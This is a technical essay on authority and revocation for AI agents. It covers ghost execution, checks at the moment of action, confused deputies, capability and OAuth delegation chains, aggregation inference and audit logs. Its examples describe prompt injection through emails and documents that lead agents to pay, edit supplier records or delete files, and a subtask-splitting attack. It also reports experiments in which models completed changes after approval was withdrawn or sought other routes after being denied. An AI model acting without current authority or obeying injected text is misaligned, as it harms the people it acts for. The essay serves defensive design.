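The threat model by Bucci and colleagues is an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a group that works on identity standards. It lists five ways in which authority can fail even though the systems involved work as designed:

- *Bounding.* The permission is wider than the task needs, or has no end.
- *Attestation.* No reliable record connects the action to the approval.
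- *Enforcement.* The system checks permission at the start but not when the agent acts.
- *Authentication.* The system cannot reliably establish who is acting, or treats proof of identity as proof of permission.
- *Interpretation.* The agent follows the wording of an instruction but not what the person meant.

All five get worse with time. The draft defines "ghost execution" as an enforcement failure in which valid credentials keep authorising actions after their purpose has ended. Every check passes because none uses the task's status. The departed manager's agent is an example.

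The draft also proposes that systems track whether the person behind a task can still direct or revoke it, which it calls the "subject agency state". There are five:

| State of the person | What happens to the agent's authority |
|---|---|
| Normal | The agent follows current instructions and accepts new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable | The agent continues under earlier instructions |
| Impaired | The agent does only what the person authorised in advance for this state, and new instructions wait |
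| Unresponsive | Authority passes to someone designated in advance |
| Permanently incapacitated | A legal arrangement takes effect, guided by the person's earlier wishes |

The scheme borrows from the law on powers of attorney. Its states are hard to tell apart. The draft proposes inferring them from signs such as how quickly a person responds and whether they are behaving as usual, but it leaves open who has the authority to make that judgement. A mistake could be serious because an order to stop is also a new instruction, so software that wrongly classed the finance manager as impaired might put her order on hold.

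### Permission during use

The idea that permission must hold throughout an activity predates AI agents. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu criticised the usual practice of checking access only at the start. Their model, usage control or UCON, has three types of requirement. Authorisations depend on attributes of the user and the resource, obligations are things the user must do, and conditions are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day. A system can check each requirement before use, during use or both.

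For authorisations, the two basic rules are:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

s is the user or program, o is the resource, ATT stands for their attributes, and r is the right s wants to exercise. The first rule allows access only if the earlier check, preA, is true, though other rules can still block it. Under the second, the system stops the use if the ongoing check, onA, becomes false. If "supplier in good standing" were an attribute in onA, a fraud review would end the agent's permission to pay, even though the agent had passed preA.

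Use can change the attributes, as when each play of a song reduces a prepaid balance. Agents also need attributes that change with use. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent with permission to buy one item asks two purchasing agents to help, and each has permission to buy one. Both pass their own checks, so together they can buy two. The remedy is to check the remaining quantity and reserve the item in one indivisible step, which leaves nothing for the other agent to buy.

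UCON fits agents only partly. Park and Sandhu wrote mostly about uses that last a while, such as reading a book online, which a system can interrupt. They also expected ongoing checks to run at intervals or after particular events. A payment takes effect at one moment, so if the system checks once a minute, a payment could still go through almost a minute after its approval was withdrawn.

### Leaving the check to the agent

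The easiest remedy is to tell the agent the rule and let it check for itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 synthetic tasks. The system prompt allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent had begun preparing or making the change, its owner withdrew the approval or altered something the approval depended on. The agent then received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often four of the models completed the task without authority, out of 36 runs in each column.

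| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Results for the fifth model, Claude Fable 5, are incomplete because Anthropic's service refused many requests under its cybersecurity rules. Among the answered runs, the figures were 17 of 22 with no signal, 0 of 23 with a notice and 17 of 27 with the status tool.

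The first column makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, its ordinary tools would have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight. The status tool helped only when the model used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in 12.

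Standard performance scores can miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro also took three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and revoked the agent's permission just before its first change to the customer's records. Four of the five models still completed all three tasks and received full credit from the official scorer.

A notice works well if it arrives in time, but the owner can withdraw an approval after the agent's last check. The service that carries out the action therefore has to check the approval as well.

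### Checking at the moment of action

Checking approval just before an action is different from checking it as part of the action. Santos-Grueiro compared the two in a system where one service held approvals and another held support tickets. After a model prepared a change to a ticket, the test withdrew the approval. Within each combination, every repetition gave the same result.

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
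|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Check that the ticket has not changed | Change made | Change made |
| Reread the approval, then write | Change refused | Change made |
| Reserve permission, then use it up as part of the write | Change refused | Change refused |

In the last design, the approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact change. The ticket service uses up the reservation and makes the change in one indivisible step. If a single service holds both the approval and the ticket, it can check the approval and change the ticket under one lock. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of these errors in AI agents, proposes a similar fix that combines separate "check" and "act" tool calls into one, which removes the time the model spends reasoning between them.

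The check also has to treat each approval as a whole. Santos-Grueiro's rule permits an action if at least one approval J passes every test:

∃J: live(J) ∧ current(J) ∧ ready(J) ∧ bound(J) ∧ eligible(J)

Nobody has revoked J, the facts behind it are current, any steps it depends on are complete, it names this exact action, and the route the agent is using is still open.

Suppose the finance manager approves version 1 of the payment list. The agent adds an invoice, and she approves version 2 but later withdraws that approval. Nobody has formally cancelled the approval of version 1. If the software checks whether any approval is live, it will find the one for version 1. If it separately checks whether any approval matches the current list, it will find the one for version 2. Both results are correct, but no live approval covers the list the agent is about to pay.

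These checks take little time. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the complete path took roughly 50 milliseconds, and the proposed checking software added less than 1 millisecond on average over a simpler checker. Competition for the same record was a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, only one could succeed, because its write made the version named in the other reservations obsolete.

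A reservation also creates a new gap, because it can remain usable after the manager withdraws the approval behind it, for up to τ + 2ε after the service issued it, where τ is its set lifetime and ε is the largest clock error. A shorter lifetime narrows the gap but makes more legitimate actions fail. In one test with 16 workers sharing a process but changing different records, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, while all finished when they had 10 seconds. The results in the table do not reflect this gap, because every withdrawal in that experiment came before the service issued a reservation.

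### Cancelling everything that depends on an approval

A long run can leave unfinished work in several places. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has put a message in another service's queue and made a reservation with a supplier. The person in charge then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees that its process has exited. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

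The obvious answer is cascading revocation, which cancels everything derived from the original approval. But the remote worker may also be doing a job for someone else. Shutting it down would interrupt valid work, and leaving it alone could let it keep using the withdrawn approval. Zhu and Wang's protocol deals with this as follows:

1. A central ledger ends the approval, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
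2. Each service involved blocks further actions that depend on it.
3. Any shared worker must switch to another approval that is sufficient by itself, or stop.
4. The services account for every message that was in transit between them.

The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. The result is indeterminate if the service offers no way to query or block pending work, and no expiry or final receipt.

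Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 small scenarios without real outside providers. Only cancelling the task, or only ending the approval centrally, did not stop an action that was already scheduled. The action failed when the receiving service had also put a block in place.

Stopping can fail even within one agent framework. Khan (2026) tested six frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*. Five could pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held back only that action's branch of the work, so another action in the same step could go ahead while the person was still deciding. Khan also found actions that took effect after a framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

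With live models, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The fault did not appear in more natural customer-service tasks, because the models made changes one at a time. Khan's repair sends every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the measured violations and added about a millisecond per write, but it cannot stop actions that bypass it.

The screen can be out of date too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case in which a user stops a run but an approval request stays on screen, and clicking "Allow" afterward still runs the step.

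### Outages and approval fatigue

In Muro's example, the fraud-status service might be unreachable when the payment is due. Bucci and colleagues would have the system refuse by default, with explicit exceptions for cases such as emergency access. Muro would also allow it to proceed, wait, check again or ask a person, as long as the organisation, not the agent, chooses in advance.

Refusing by default means an outage at the approval service can stop every agent that depends on it. A company could limit this by requiring a fresh check only for actions it cannot undo. During an outage, an agent could then keep reading invoices based on a recent check, but could not pay them.

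*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for other ways to proceed after a user denies permission. This was useful in Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks. When the service refused to publish code to the live system, three frontier models followed their instructions and published it to a separately approved test system in 11 of 12 runs. An agent without an approved alternative might look for an unauthorised one.

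Each request to renew permission uses up some of the person's attention, even though asking again seems the safest option. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about their effects. A habitual click creates a new record of approval but is poor evidence that the person still wants the work done.

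One remedy is to ask for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Sandboxing helps less with payments, which take effect outside any sandbox. Simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) suggest that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter, though the results depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire. I think one clear request to approve the final payment list would serve the finance manager better than a prompt for every email the agent opens.

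Some products use a model to review actions instead of repeatedly prompting the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this was often the only alternative, and that users might have little or no control over the reviewer.

### The race between withdrawing and acting

Even an attentive manager with a working connection can withdraw permission too late. Bucci and colleagues describe a withdrawal and a request as concurrent in Lamport's sense, so the two are always in a race. A service can only fix the point at which it decides their order, such as when it locks the payment record, and honour every withdrawal that reaches it before then. The manager also needs to know where that point is, because telling the agent is not enough if her withdrawal counts only when the bank receives it.

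What she can still prevent depends on how far the action has gone. The bank may be able to cancel a queued payment. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that cancelling the agent's access will not bring back confidential prices it has already emailed to the supplier.

The same delay arises in law. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revocation at common law ends an agent's actual authority but not necessarily its ostensible authority, which is the authority the principal has led others to believe it has. If a company has told suppliers that its agent can place orders, an order placed an hour after the revocation may still bind the company, provided the supplier acted in good faith and had not heard about the change. The paper proposes sending each revocation directly to the other parties' systems and recording when it arrives, so that everyone can tell how long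 the agent's orders could still bind the company.

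## Authority passed from one agent or service to the next

An agent can use a valid permission for the wrong request. The risk grows when work passes through several agents and services, because each has its own permissions in addition to those that came with the task. Security engineers call this fault the confused deputy, after an incident from the 1970s.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

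Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had special permission to write files in a system directory called SYSX, because it kept usage statistics there.

One customer told the compiler to write its output to (SYSX)BILL, the file that held the company's billing information. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost the information.

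Every check had worked as designed. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence for SYSX and the customer who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write.

None of the obvious fixes solved the problem. If the compiler had rejected every file name in SYSX, it would have blocked people with a legitimate right to write there. If it had rejected only the billing file, other sensitive files would have stayed exposed. The engineers then added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. But some programs soon needed more than two, and some permissions did not involve files.

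### An agent with several credentials

Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay invoices. The agent has a token for the mailbox, a credential for payments and, for a different job, an administrator's key to the supplier database. A supplier emails new bank details and asks for its record to be updated. If the agent makes the change with the administrator's key, the database accepts it because the key is valid, even though the manager asked only for payments and the supplier has no access to the database.

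*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes a similar case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the task is read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes out. The payment service can verify who is calling, but not that the request began in an email.

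They also point out how agents differ from the compiler. A model's choice of action depends on its prompt and can vary from run to run. An agent's authority comes from a mix of people, companies and services. The harmful request can arrive as ordinary text inside a document, whereas the compiler's customer had to type a command.

### A rule for passing authority on

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, proposes a rule under which a service would refuse such actions. A privilege is a pair (o, r), where o is an operation and r is a resource, such as (pay, invoice A). When a principal p makes a request, p selects some of the privileges in its full set, Priv(p). This selection is the authority context at the origin:

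C(0) ⊆ Priv(p)

The work then proceeds through steps s(0), s(1), …, s(n), and each step s(i) has its own authority context C(i). The move from one step to the next is valid only if two conditions hold:

PoR(s(i), s(i+1)) and C(i+1) ⊆ C(i)

A chain has proof of continuity if every move from one step to the next meets two conditions. The first is proof of relationship (PoR), which is evidence that the new step directly continues the previous one as part of the same request. The second is attenuation, which means that the new step receives no more authority than the previous one had, and often less.

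It takes two lines to prove that no step can exceed the origin's authority:

1. Each context is a subset of the one before it, so C(n) ⊆ C(n−1) ⊆ … ⊆ C(0).
2. Every privilege in C(n) is therefore also in C(0).

It also follows that a privilege dropped at one step cannot reappear later in the chain.

Attenuation still allows agents to delegate. Bucci and colleagues warn that banning delegation leads people to share credentials instead, which gives the recipient everything the credential permits.

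Authority can also widen by accident. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes two faults in one company's AI platform, neither of which involved an attacker. In one, the software failed to tie a user's session to a workspace and silently fell back to the user's broader access. In the other, an interface reported success although it had not applied the workspace's limits. Engineers fixed both by making the request fail instead.

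### The invoice run in three hops

Suppose the finance manager has approved invoices A, B and C. She also has permission to edit supplier records, but she doesn't include that permission in this request.

| Step | Authority context |
|---|---|
| The manager's request | C(0) = {(read, mailbox), (pay, A), (pay, B), (pay, C)} |
| Hop 1: the agent | C(1) = {(read, mailbox), (pay, A), (pay, B), (pay, C)} |
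| Hop 2: the sub-agent | C(2) = {(pay, A), (pay, B)} |
| Hop 3: the payment service | C(3) = {(pay, A)} |

The agent keeps the whole set because it has to read the invoices and divide up the work. The sub-agent receives only its two invoices, and the payment service receives only the one it is about to pay.

Suppose the attachment to invoice A contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details. The privilege (edit, supplier record) is not in C(0), so it cannot be in C(2). The sub-agent may have a working key to the supplier database, but a database that follows the rule will check C(2) and reject the change. The sub-agent cannot pay invoice C or read the mailbox either. If it needs to do either, the agent must send it a new request that includes the relevant privilege.

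These sets would not have prevented the double payment. The privilege (pay, A) is still in C(3) after the first payment, so a second request to pay A passes the same test. Preventing the second payment requires an idempotency key or a limit on how many times the privilege can be used. The sets also cannot represent the manager's instruction to wait until she had seen the list, so she would have to withhold the payment privileges until then.

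### Why a valid credential does not identify the request

Most services check possession, meaning that they ask whether the caller has a credential that permits this operation on this resource. Gallo shows why this cannot be enough by describing each use of a privilege as an event (o, r, ℓ), where ℓ is its lineage, the chain of steps that led to it. If A is the service's decision, a check based on possession alone gives the same answer for any two lineages:

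A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ′)

Suppose a database administrator asks the sub-agent to correct a supplier's bank details, and a stranger later asks for the same change by email. Both requests lead to the same operation on the same record with the same key. A service that ignores ℓ must accept both or refuse both.

Tying the credential to its holder does not solve this, because in this example the rightful holder makes both calls. Some token standards tie the two together by making the caller prove that it has a particular cryptographic key, which stops a thief from using a stolen token.

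Gallo concludes from this that a system cannot rule out confused deputies if it ignores the lineage of requests and lets agents keep permissions of their own. Since most services need some permissions of their own, Gallo proposes that they check the lineage.

The theorem is nearly true by definition, because a check that ignores a request's history can't use that history to tell two requests apart. Gallo also counts single-use numbers, timestamps and idempotency keys as lineage information when a service reads them, so any fix that works will count as a form of continuity. The theorem is still a useful test of a proposed fix. The fix must give the service some information about the request behind the action, and the service must use that information.

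Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that failed this test. It signed the permissions and the request as separate documents, and an attacker attached a different request to valid permissions. The developers responded by covering both with one signature.

### What capabilities preserve

Hardy's own solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the output file. The customer cannot supply a capability for the billing file unless they already have one. Because each capability combines the file's identity with permission to use it, the compiler never has to examine a file name or choose which authority to use.

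A capability thus ties authority to the call that passes it on. Gallo treats this link as continuity across a single step. The link can break if an agent keeps the capability after the call. For example, an agent that receives a capability for the supplier database in one job and uses it in another is again relying on possession alone.

Capabilities also fail to prevent some confused deputy attacks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this in a small formal programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). Capabilities stop an attacker who supplies the target, as the compiler's customer did, but not one who influences what a program writes to a target it is already allowed to use. In one of the paper's examples, a web server copies an attacker's text into a protected database.

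The invoice agent has the same weakness. It needs a capability to write to the payment list, and a supplier's email can give it a false account number. The agent then writes that false number to the correct file, with valid permission.

As an alternative, Rajani and colleagues track the provenance of data. Software labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks writing the value to any resource that this source could not have changed directly. In their formal language, the full version prevents every confused deputy attack, including attacks that influence only which branch of a program runs.

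This method needs more checking while the program runs, and it can block legitimate work. For example, the bill for using a compiler has to depend on the customer's source code, although the customer must not be able to edit the billing file. Programmers can therefore mark parts of a program as deliberate exceptions. An invoice agent would need many exceptions, because the amounts it pays come from suppliers' documents.

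Several newer token formats carry capabilities across a chain of services. One is the macaroon, a token whose holder can add restrictions but cannot remove them. Gallo points out that anyone who obtains a macaroon can still use it for other work unless a restriction names the request. Tallam describes a 2026 design that adds identity and a record of origin to the token at every hop. Checking such a token took 0.049 milliseconds, and the trial software rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Bucci and colleagues favour two formats, ZCAP and UCAN, in which the agent signs the request and the delegation together.

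### What token exchange preserves

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693* (2020), define an extension called token exchange for passing access from one service to the next:

1. A service receives a request with the user's token.
2. It sends this token to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and asks for one it can use with a second service.
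3. The authorisation server applies its own policy and returns a new token, which may carry narrower permissions.
4. The first service calls the second with the new token.

The new token can allow either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it identifies only the user, so the second service cannot detect that another program is acting. With delegation, it identifies both the user and the current actor. If the work passes through more hops, the token can also list the earlier actors. For example, a token sent to a payment service might show that the sub-agent is acting for the manager and that the agent came before it.

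The standard guarantees less than such a list suggests. The authorisation server can narrow the permissions at each hop but does not have to. Services must ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, because the standard treats those names as "informational only". The exchange does not link the old token closely to the new one, so cancelling one does not necessarily cancel the other.

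A token's list of earlier actors can be false even when the signature is valid. According to *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (2026), the standard does not require the authorisation server to check that the user's token and the actor's token belong to the same task. A compromised agent could therefore obtain a correctly signed token recording a delegation that never happened. An auditor who trusted the list might blame the wrong agent.

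Members of the OAuth working group discussed this in March 2026. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services argued that each authorisation server has to make its own risk decision, partly because an agent often cannot know in advance which other agents it will need. He added that a full chain reveals past dealings to whoever receives it. Chiradeep Chhaya (2026), who had raised the problem, agreed that the fix belongs in a separate standard and conceded that a real incident cited as a precedent was less similar than it had first seemed. Chhaya still wanted the guidance to name the attacks, because no major authorisation server was known to check for them.

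Work on such standards is under way. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for extending, disclosing and validating the list of actors. A separate specification, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026), covers passing identity and authorisation between domains. It was awaiting publication in August.

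The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Limit on the authority passed on | Link to the original request | What a later service learns about earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object capabilities | A holder can pass on only what it has | For a single call | Nothing, unless the system adds a record |
| Token exchange | Depends on the authorisation server's policy | None required | At most a list of names that it cannot verify |
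| Proof-of-Continuity | Each step's set is within the previous one | At every step | That an unbroken chain leads back to the origin |

The last row describes a mathematical model. Gallo supplies proofs, but no working system or measurements.

### Combining results from several sources

An agent can have permission for everything it reads and still produce something that its user should not see. Tallam calls this aggregation inference. If an agent reads sources d₁ to dⱼ, all with permission, and combines them into a result r, then

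f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ) → r

and someone still has to decide whether the user may have r. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that combines a calendar, location data, emails and contacts, and so reveals a relationship that none of them shows separately.

Database researchers have long known that a series of harmless statistical queries can expose one person's record. Agents make the problem harder because they process data with a neural network whose behaviour nobody has fully specified. The agent may also find new sources as it works, and the user may never learn which ones it used.

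In Tallam's main example, an analyst studying a company before an acquisition asks for any liabilities that could change its value. One agent divides the request into financial records, legal documents and a review committee's memo. A retrieval agent has access to the first two but not to the committee's workspace, and a third agent writes the summary. The retrieval agent is right not to open the memo. But the memo describes a possible liability, so the summary will mislead the analyst unless it states that a source is missing.

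The subset rule doesn't settle whether the agents may combine what they read. The analyst's C(0) can include permission to read both X and Y, and every step can stay within C(0), even if no one has decided whether the analyst may see what X and Y reveal together. Gallo's model also covers only a single chain of steps. It leaves for later work what should happen when two chains join, which is where an agent would combine their results.

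Tallam cites an attack in which a legitimate request was split into subtasks that were each harmless but together broke security policy. The attack succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. In another study, a monitor that tracked how results depended on earlier calls and messages raised compliance with company policies from 48% to 93%. The tests were different, so this improvement doesn't show how well the monitor would stop the attack.

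A company can keep a list of the sources behind each result and forbid particular combinations in advance, but foreseeing every combination that matters is much harder. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved, and Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, consider it one of the two main gaps in the field.

Permissions to act can combine in a similar way. Suppose one manager lets an agent add new suppliers and another lets it pay any supplier on file. The agent can now add a supplier and pay it, which neither manager intended. Gallo's rule helps here only if the second manager's request names particular suppliers. If the request covers every supplier on file, it also covers the new one, so the rule doesn't block the payment.

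### Objections and replies

#### Linking an action to its cause

Gallo's proof assumes that nobody can forge the link between two steps, and leaves how to build these links to other work. The reply is that tokens and capabilities must also be unforgeable, and that engineers could build the links with trusted hardware or signed credentials.

That addresses forgery, but the system must also decide which request caused an action. Gallo allows a service to start a new chain with its own privileges, as the compiler must to write its statistics. An agent that has read a supplier's email requesting a change of bank details could treat the change as its own routine work and start a new chain with its database key. The subset rule would not prevent this, because no set has grown. Gallo acknowledges this gap and leaves it to the software that enforces the model.

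The gap is serious for language models because the manager's request and the supplier's email are in the same context, and either could have prompted a given tool call. A cautious harness could attribute every tool call during a task to the manager's request and never let the model start a new chain. Separate software would then have to do any housekeeping that needs other privileges.

#### Translating permissions between systems

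Two systems rarely describe permissions in the same terms. Gallo therefore adds a translation T between them, and the rule becomes:

C(i+1) ⊆ T(C(i))

Suppose the company's system has the privilege (pay, A), but the bank recognises only "make payments from this account". If T translates the first into the second, the bank will accept a payment of any size to anyone without breaking the rule. Gallo replies that the error is in the translation, not the model. That is correct, but the guarantee then depends on the translation being correct, and Gallo leaves checking translations to future work.

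Within one company, a gateway in front of the bank could keep the narrower set and check each payment against it. Between companies, each side may not know exactly what the other's terms mean. Bucci and colleagues warn that a record can pass from one company to another intact and still mislead its readers.

#### Steps that need more authority than the origin had

Gallo says C(0) lists what the finance manager is entitled to cause. If it listed only what she could do herself, she could not have the bank make a payment, because she cannot move money inside its systems. She is entitled to cause a payment, so the bank can use its own systems to make it. The compiler's customer was not entitled to cause a change to the billing file, so the compiler's permission should not have counted.

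Bucci and colleagues also allow an agent to combine the authority it received with its own. In their example, Alice gives Bob one permission, and Bob passes it to Carol along with one he already had. Bob may do this as long as he has all the authority he passes on. Under Gallo's rule, Bob's own permission would belong to a separate chain that starts with him. If Carol needs both permissions for one action, the two chains have to join, which the model does not yet cover.

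#### Permitted actions that the principal did not want

An agent can stay within its authority and still do the wrong thing. For example, it may pay invoice A although the goods never arrived. The payment is within its authority because (pay, A) is in every set. Bucci and colleagues compare this to asking someone to buy milk and getting the wrong kind.

Gallo claims only that the rule limits the damage. If a user asks an agent to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions to delete files, the agent may attempt the deletion. A service that follows the rule refuses, because the request included only (summarise, document). A smaller C(0) permits fewer unwanted actions.

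People write instructions such as "pay the invoices" rather than lists of privileges, so software has to translate each instruction into such a list. Tallam reports that one system that does this, PAuth, completed every harmless task in its tests and raised a warning for every injected attack. Surapani and colleagues caution that the translation can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could lead to a request for more privileges than the user intended.

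In the invoice run, ordinary software could build the set from the payment list that the manager approved, naming each invoice, amount and account. A supplier's email could not then add a payment after she approved the list. The email could still have put a false account number on the list before she saw it, and she would have to notice the false number herself.

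## What a record must show for an action to be traced

If the finance manager overlooks a false account number and a payment goes to a thief, the company will want to know which email the number came from. By then the harness may have compacted the agent's context, and the email may no longer be in it. The company can still find the answer if it kept a separate record of what the agent read and did.

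### Memory and record

An agent's memory keeps the run going, while the record lets someone check it later. Either can survive without the other:

| | Record kept | Record lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Context kept** | The instruction to wait is still in the agent's context, and a log holds every message and payment | The agent still has the whole conversation, but several programs share the payment key and nobody logged which one used it |
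| **Context lost** | Compaction drops the instruction, but a separate log holds the manager's message, the summary and the payment request | The container fails and destroys the session, which was the only copy |

An agent that has lost its context may say it never received an instruction to wait. If the record survives, an auditor can still compare the manager's message with each summary and find the compaction that dropped the instruction. When only the context survives, the agent can describe every payment in detail, but no independent evidence links those payments to its run. Improving an agent's memory therefore does not make its actions traceable. A file that serves as both context and record has to survive compactions and rollbacks unchanged.

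### What to record for each action

An agent may open thousands of files without anyone needing to know the details. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the record needs seven things:

| Field | What it holds | Question the auditor cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or organisation the agent acted for | Did this payment come from the finance manager's request or from someone else's? |
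| Delegation chain | Each agent and service that passed the task on | Which of the two agents requested each payment, and who gave it the work? |
| Permission in force | What the credential and the approval allowed at that moment | Did the manager's approval of this supplier still stand when the payment left? |
| Context received | The text the model had when it chose the action | Was the instruction to wait still there, and did the agent's notes list the first payment? |
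| Request | The exact call, including any idempotency key | Did the harness send one request twice, or did the model make two requests? |
| Outcome | What the bank did, and when the reply arrived | Did the harness crash before or after the bank accepted the payment? |
| Link to the preceding event | The message or result that led to this step | Had the withdrawal reached the sub-agent before it asked for the second payment? |

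The permission has to go into the record at the time of the action. If the auditor checks the approval system on Wednesday, it will list the supplier as withdrawn, whatever the supplier's status was when the payment was made.

The context matters more for agents than for other software. An engineer can usually work out why an ordinary program acted by reading its code and its input, but a model's choice depends on everything in its context. The company therefore has to keep that text, or enough to rebuild it.

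Surapani and colleagues recommend a similar list, and add whether the software controlling the call allowed or refused it, and which rule it applied. For the links, they point to PROV-DM, a standard vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium with relations such as "used" and "acted on behalf of". The sub-agent acted on behalf of the agent, and the agent acted on behalf of the manager. A reader can follow these links from a payment back to the person who asked for it.

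The company and the bank each hold part of the record. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, divides the record into four parts that different parties could supply: whether the agent had permission, which person authorised this exact action, what the agent did, and whether the software enforced the rules. The parts can share a fingerprint of the action so that an auditor can match them up. The same fingerprint will not match if one system stores it as raw bytes and another stores it as text. A match shows only that two parts concern the same action, and either part could still be false.

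### Calls that are authenticated but unattributed

Suppose the bank's log shows a call, made with a valid company key, for the second payment of 480 euros. The call is authenticated because the bank has verified the key, but it is unattributed if nobody can trace it to a task that a person approved. Surapani and colleagues consider such a call more dangerous than one without a valid credential, because it passes every check and looks legitimate.

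An action can be impossible to trace even if every agent has a valid identity and its own log. An agent may leave out the manager's limits when it summarises her request, so they never reach the last step. Logs from different systems may use different formats and clocks. One company may delete its log before another starts to investigate.

To show how common the problem is, Surapani and colleagues cite a survey in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. Strata, which paid for the survey, also uses "human sponsor" on its blog, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the non-profit that ran it, wrote "a human or system" in its original announcement. The 28% may therefore include organisations that could trace some actions only to another system, so the share that can always find a person may be lower.

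The survey collected 285 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata, which sells software for managing AI agents' identities, helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the remaining answers: 46% could trace actions in some environments, 9% could not trace them at all, and 16% were unsure.

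Surapani and colleagues conclude that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. That overstates the result, since nearly half of the respondents had partial tracing, and the survey counted people's answers rather than deployments. The figure suggests only that complete tracing was uncommon, and it is a year-old estimate from a sponsor with a commercial interest.

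The way companies grant access makes the problem worse. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 18% of respondents said they based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. Respondents more often reported relying on preset rules, the permissions of the person making the request, or a shared account. If the invoice agent logs in as the finance manager, the bank's log will show her name on payments she never saw.

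### Making changes to a log detectable

Someone who takes over an agent may also try to erase the evidence. A hash-chained log makes this detectable by building a fingerprint of each entry into the next one:

h_i = H(e_i, h_{i−1})

Here e_i is the entry at position i, h_i is its fingerprint and H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone changes "480 euros" to "48 euros" in entry 5, that entry's fingerprint changes and no longer fits entry 6. Correcting entry 6 breaks entry 7, and so on to the end of the record.

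A forger who controls the whole log can recompute every later fingerprint and produce a consistent false log. To detect this, the auditor needs a copy of the latest fingerprint that was saved before the forgery, somewhere the forger cannot reach. Signed files have the same weakness when an attacker rolls them back to an earlier version, as the attack on AGENTS.md showed.

Checking one entry in a long chain is slow because the auditor has to recompute the chain, so many systems use a Merkle tree. Software computes a fingerprint for every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the software needs to supply only one neighbouring fingerprint at each level. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, because 10,000 is between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, the proof takes 448 bytes. A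 similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

#### What a receipt proves

Software can also issue a signed receipt for each decision. He and Yu distinguish four levels of evidence for the receipts of their Continuity Kernel, which decides which changes to an agent's state take effect:

| Level | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Structural | The receipt has the right format and a valid signature under the key it names |
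| Attested | A trusted kernel key vouches for the decision and its reason, though the kernel may have judged wrongly |
| Replay | Rerunning the decision with the saved inputs and rules gives the same result |
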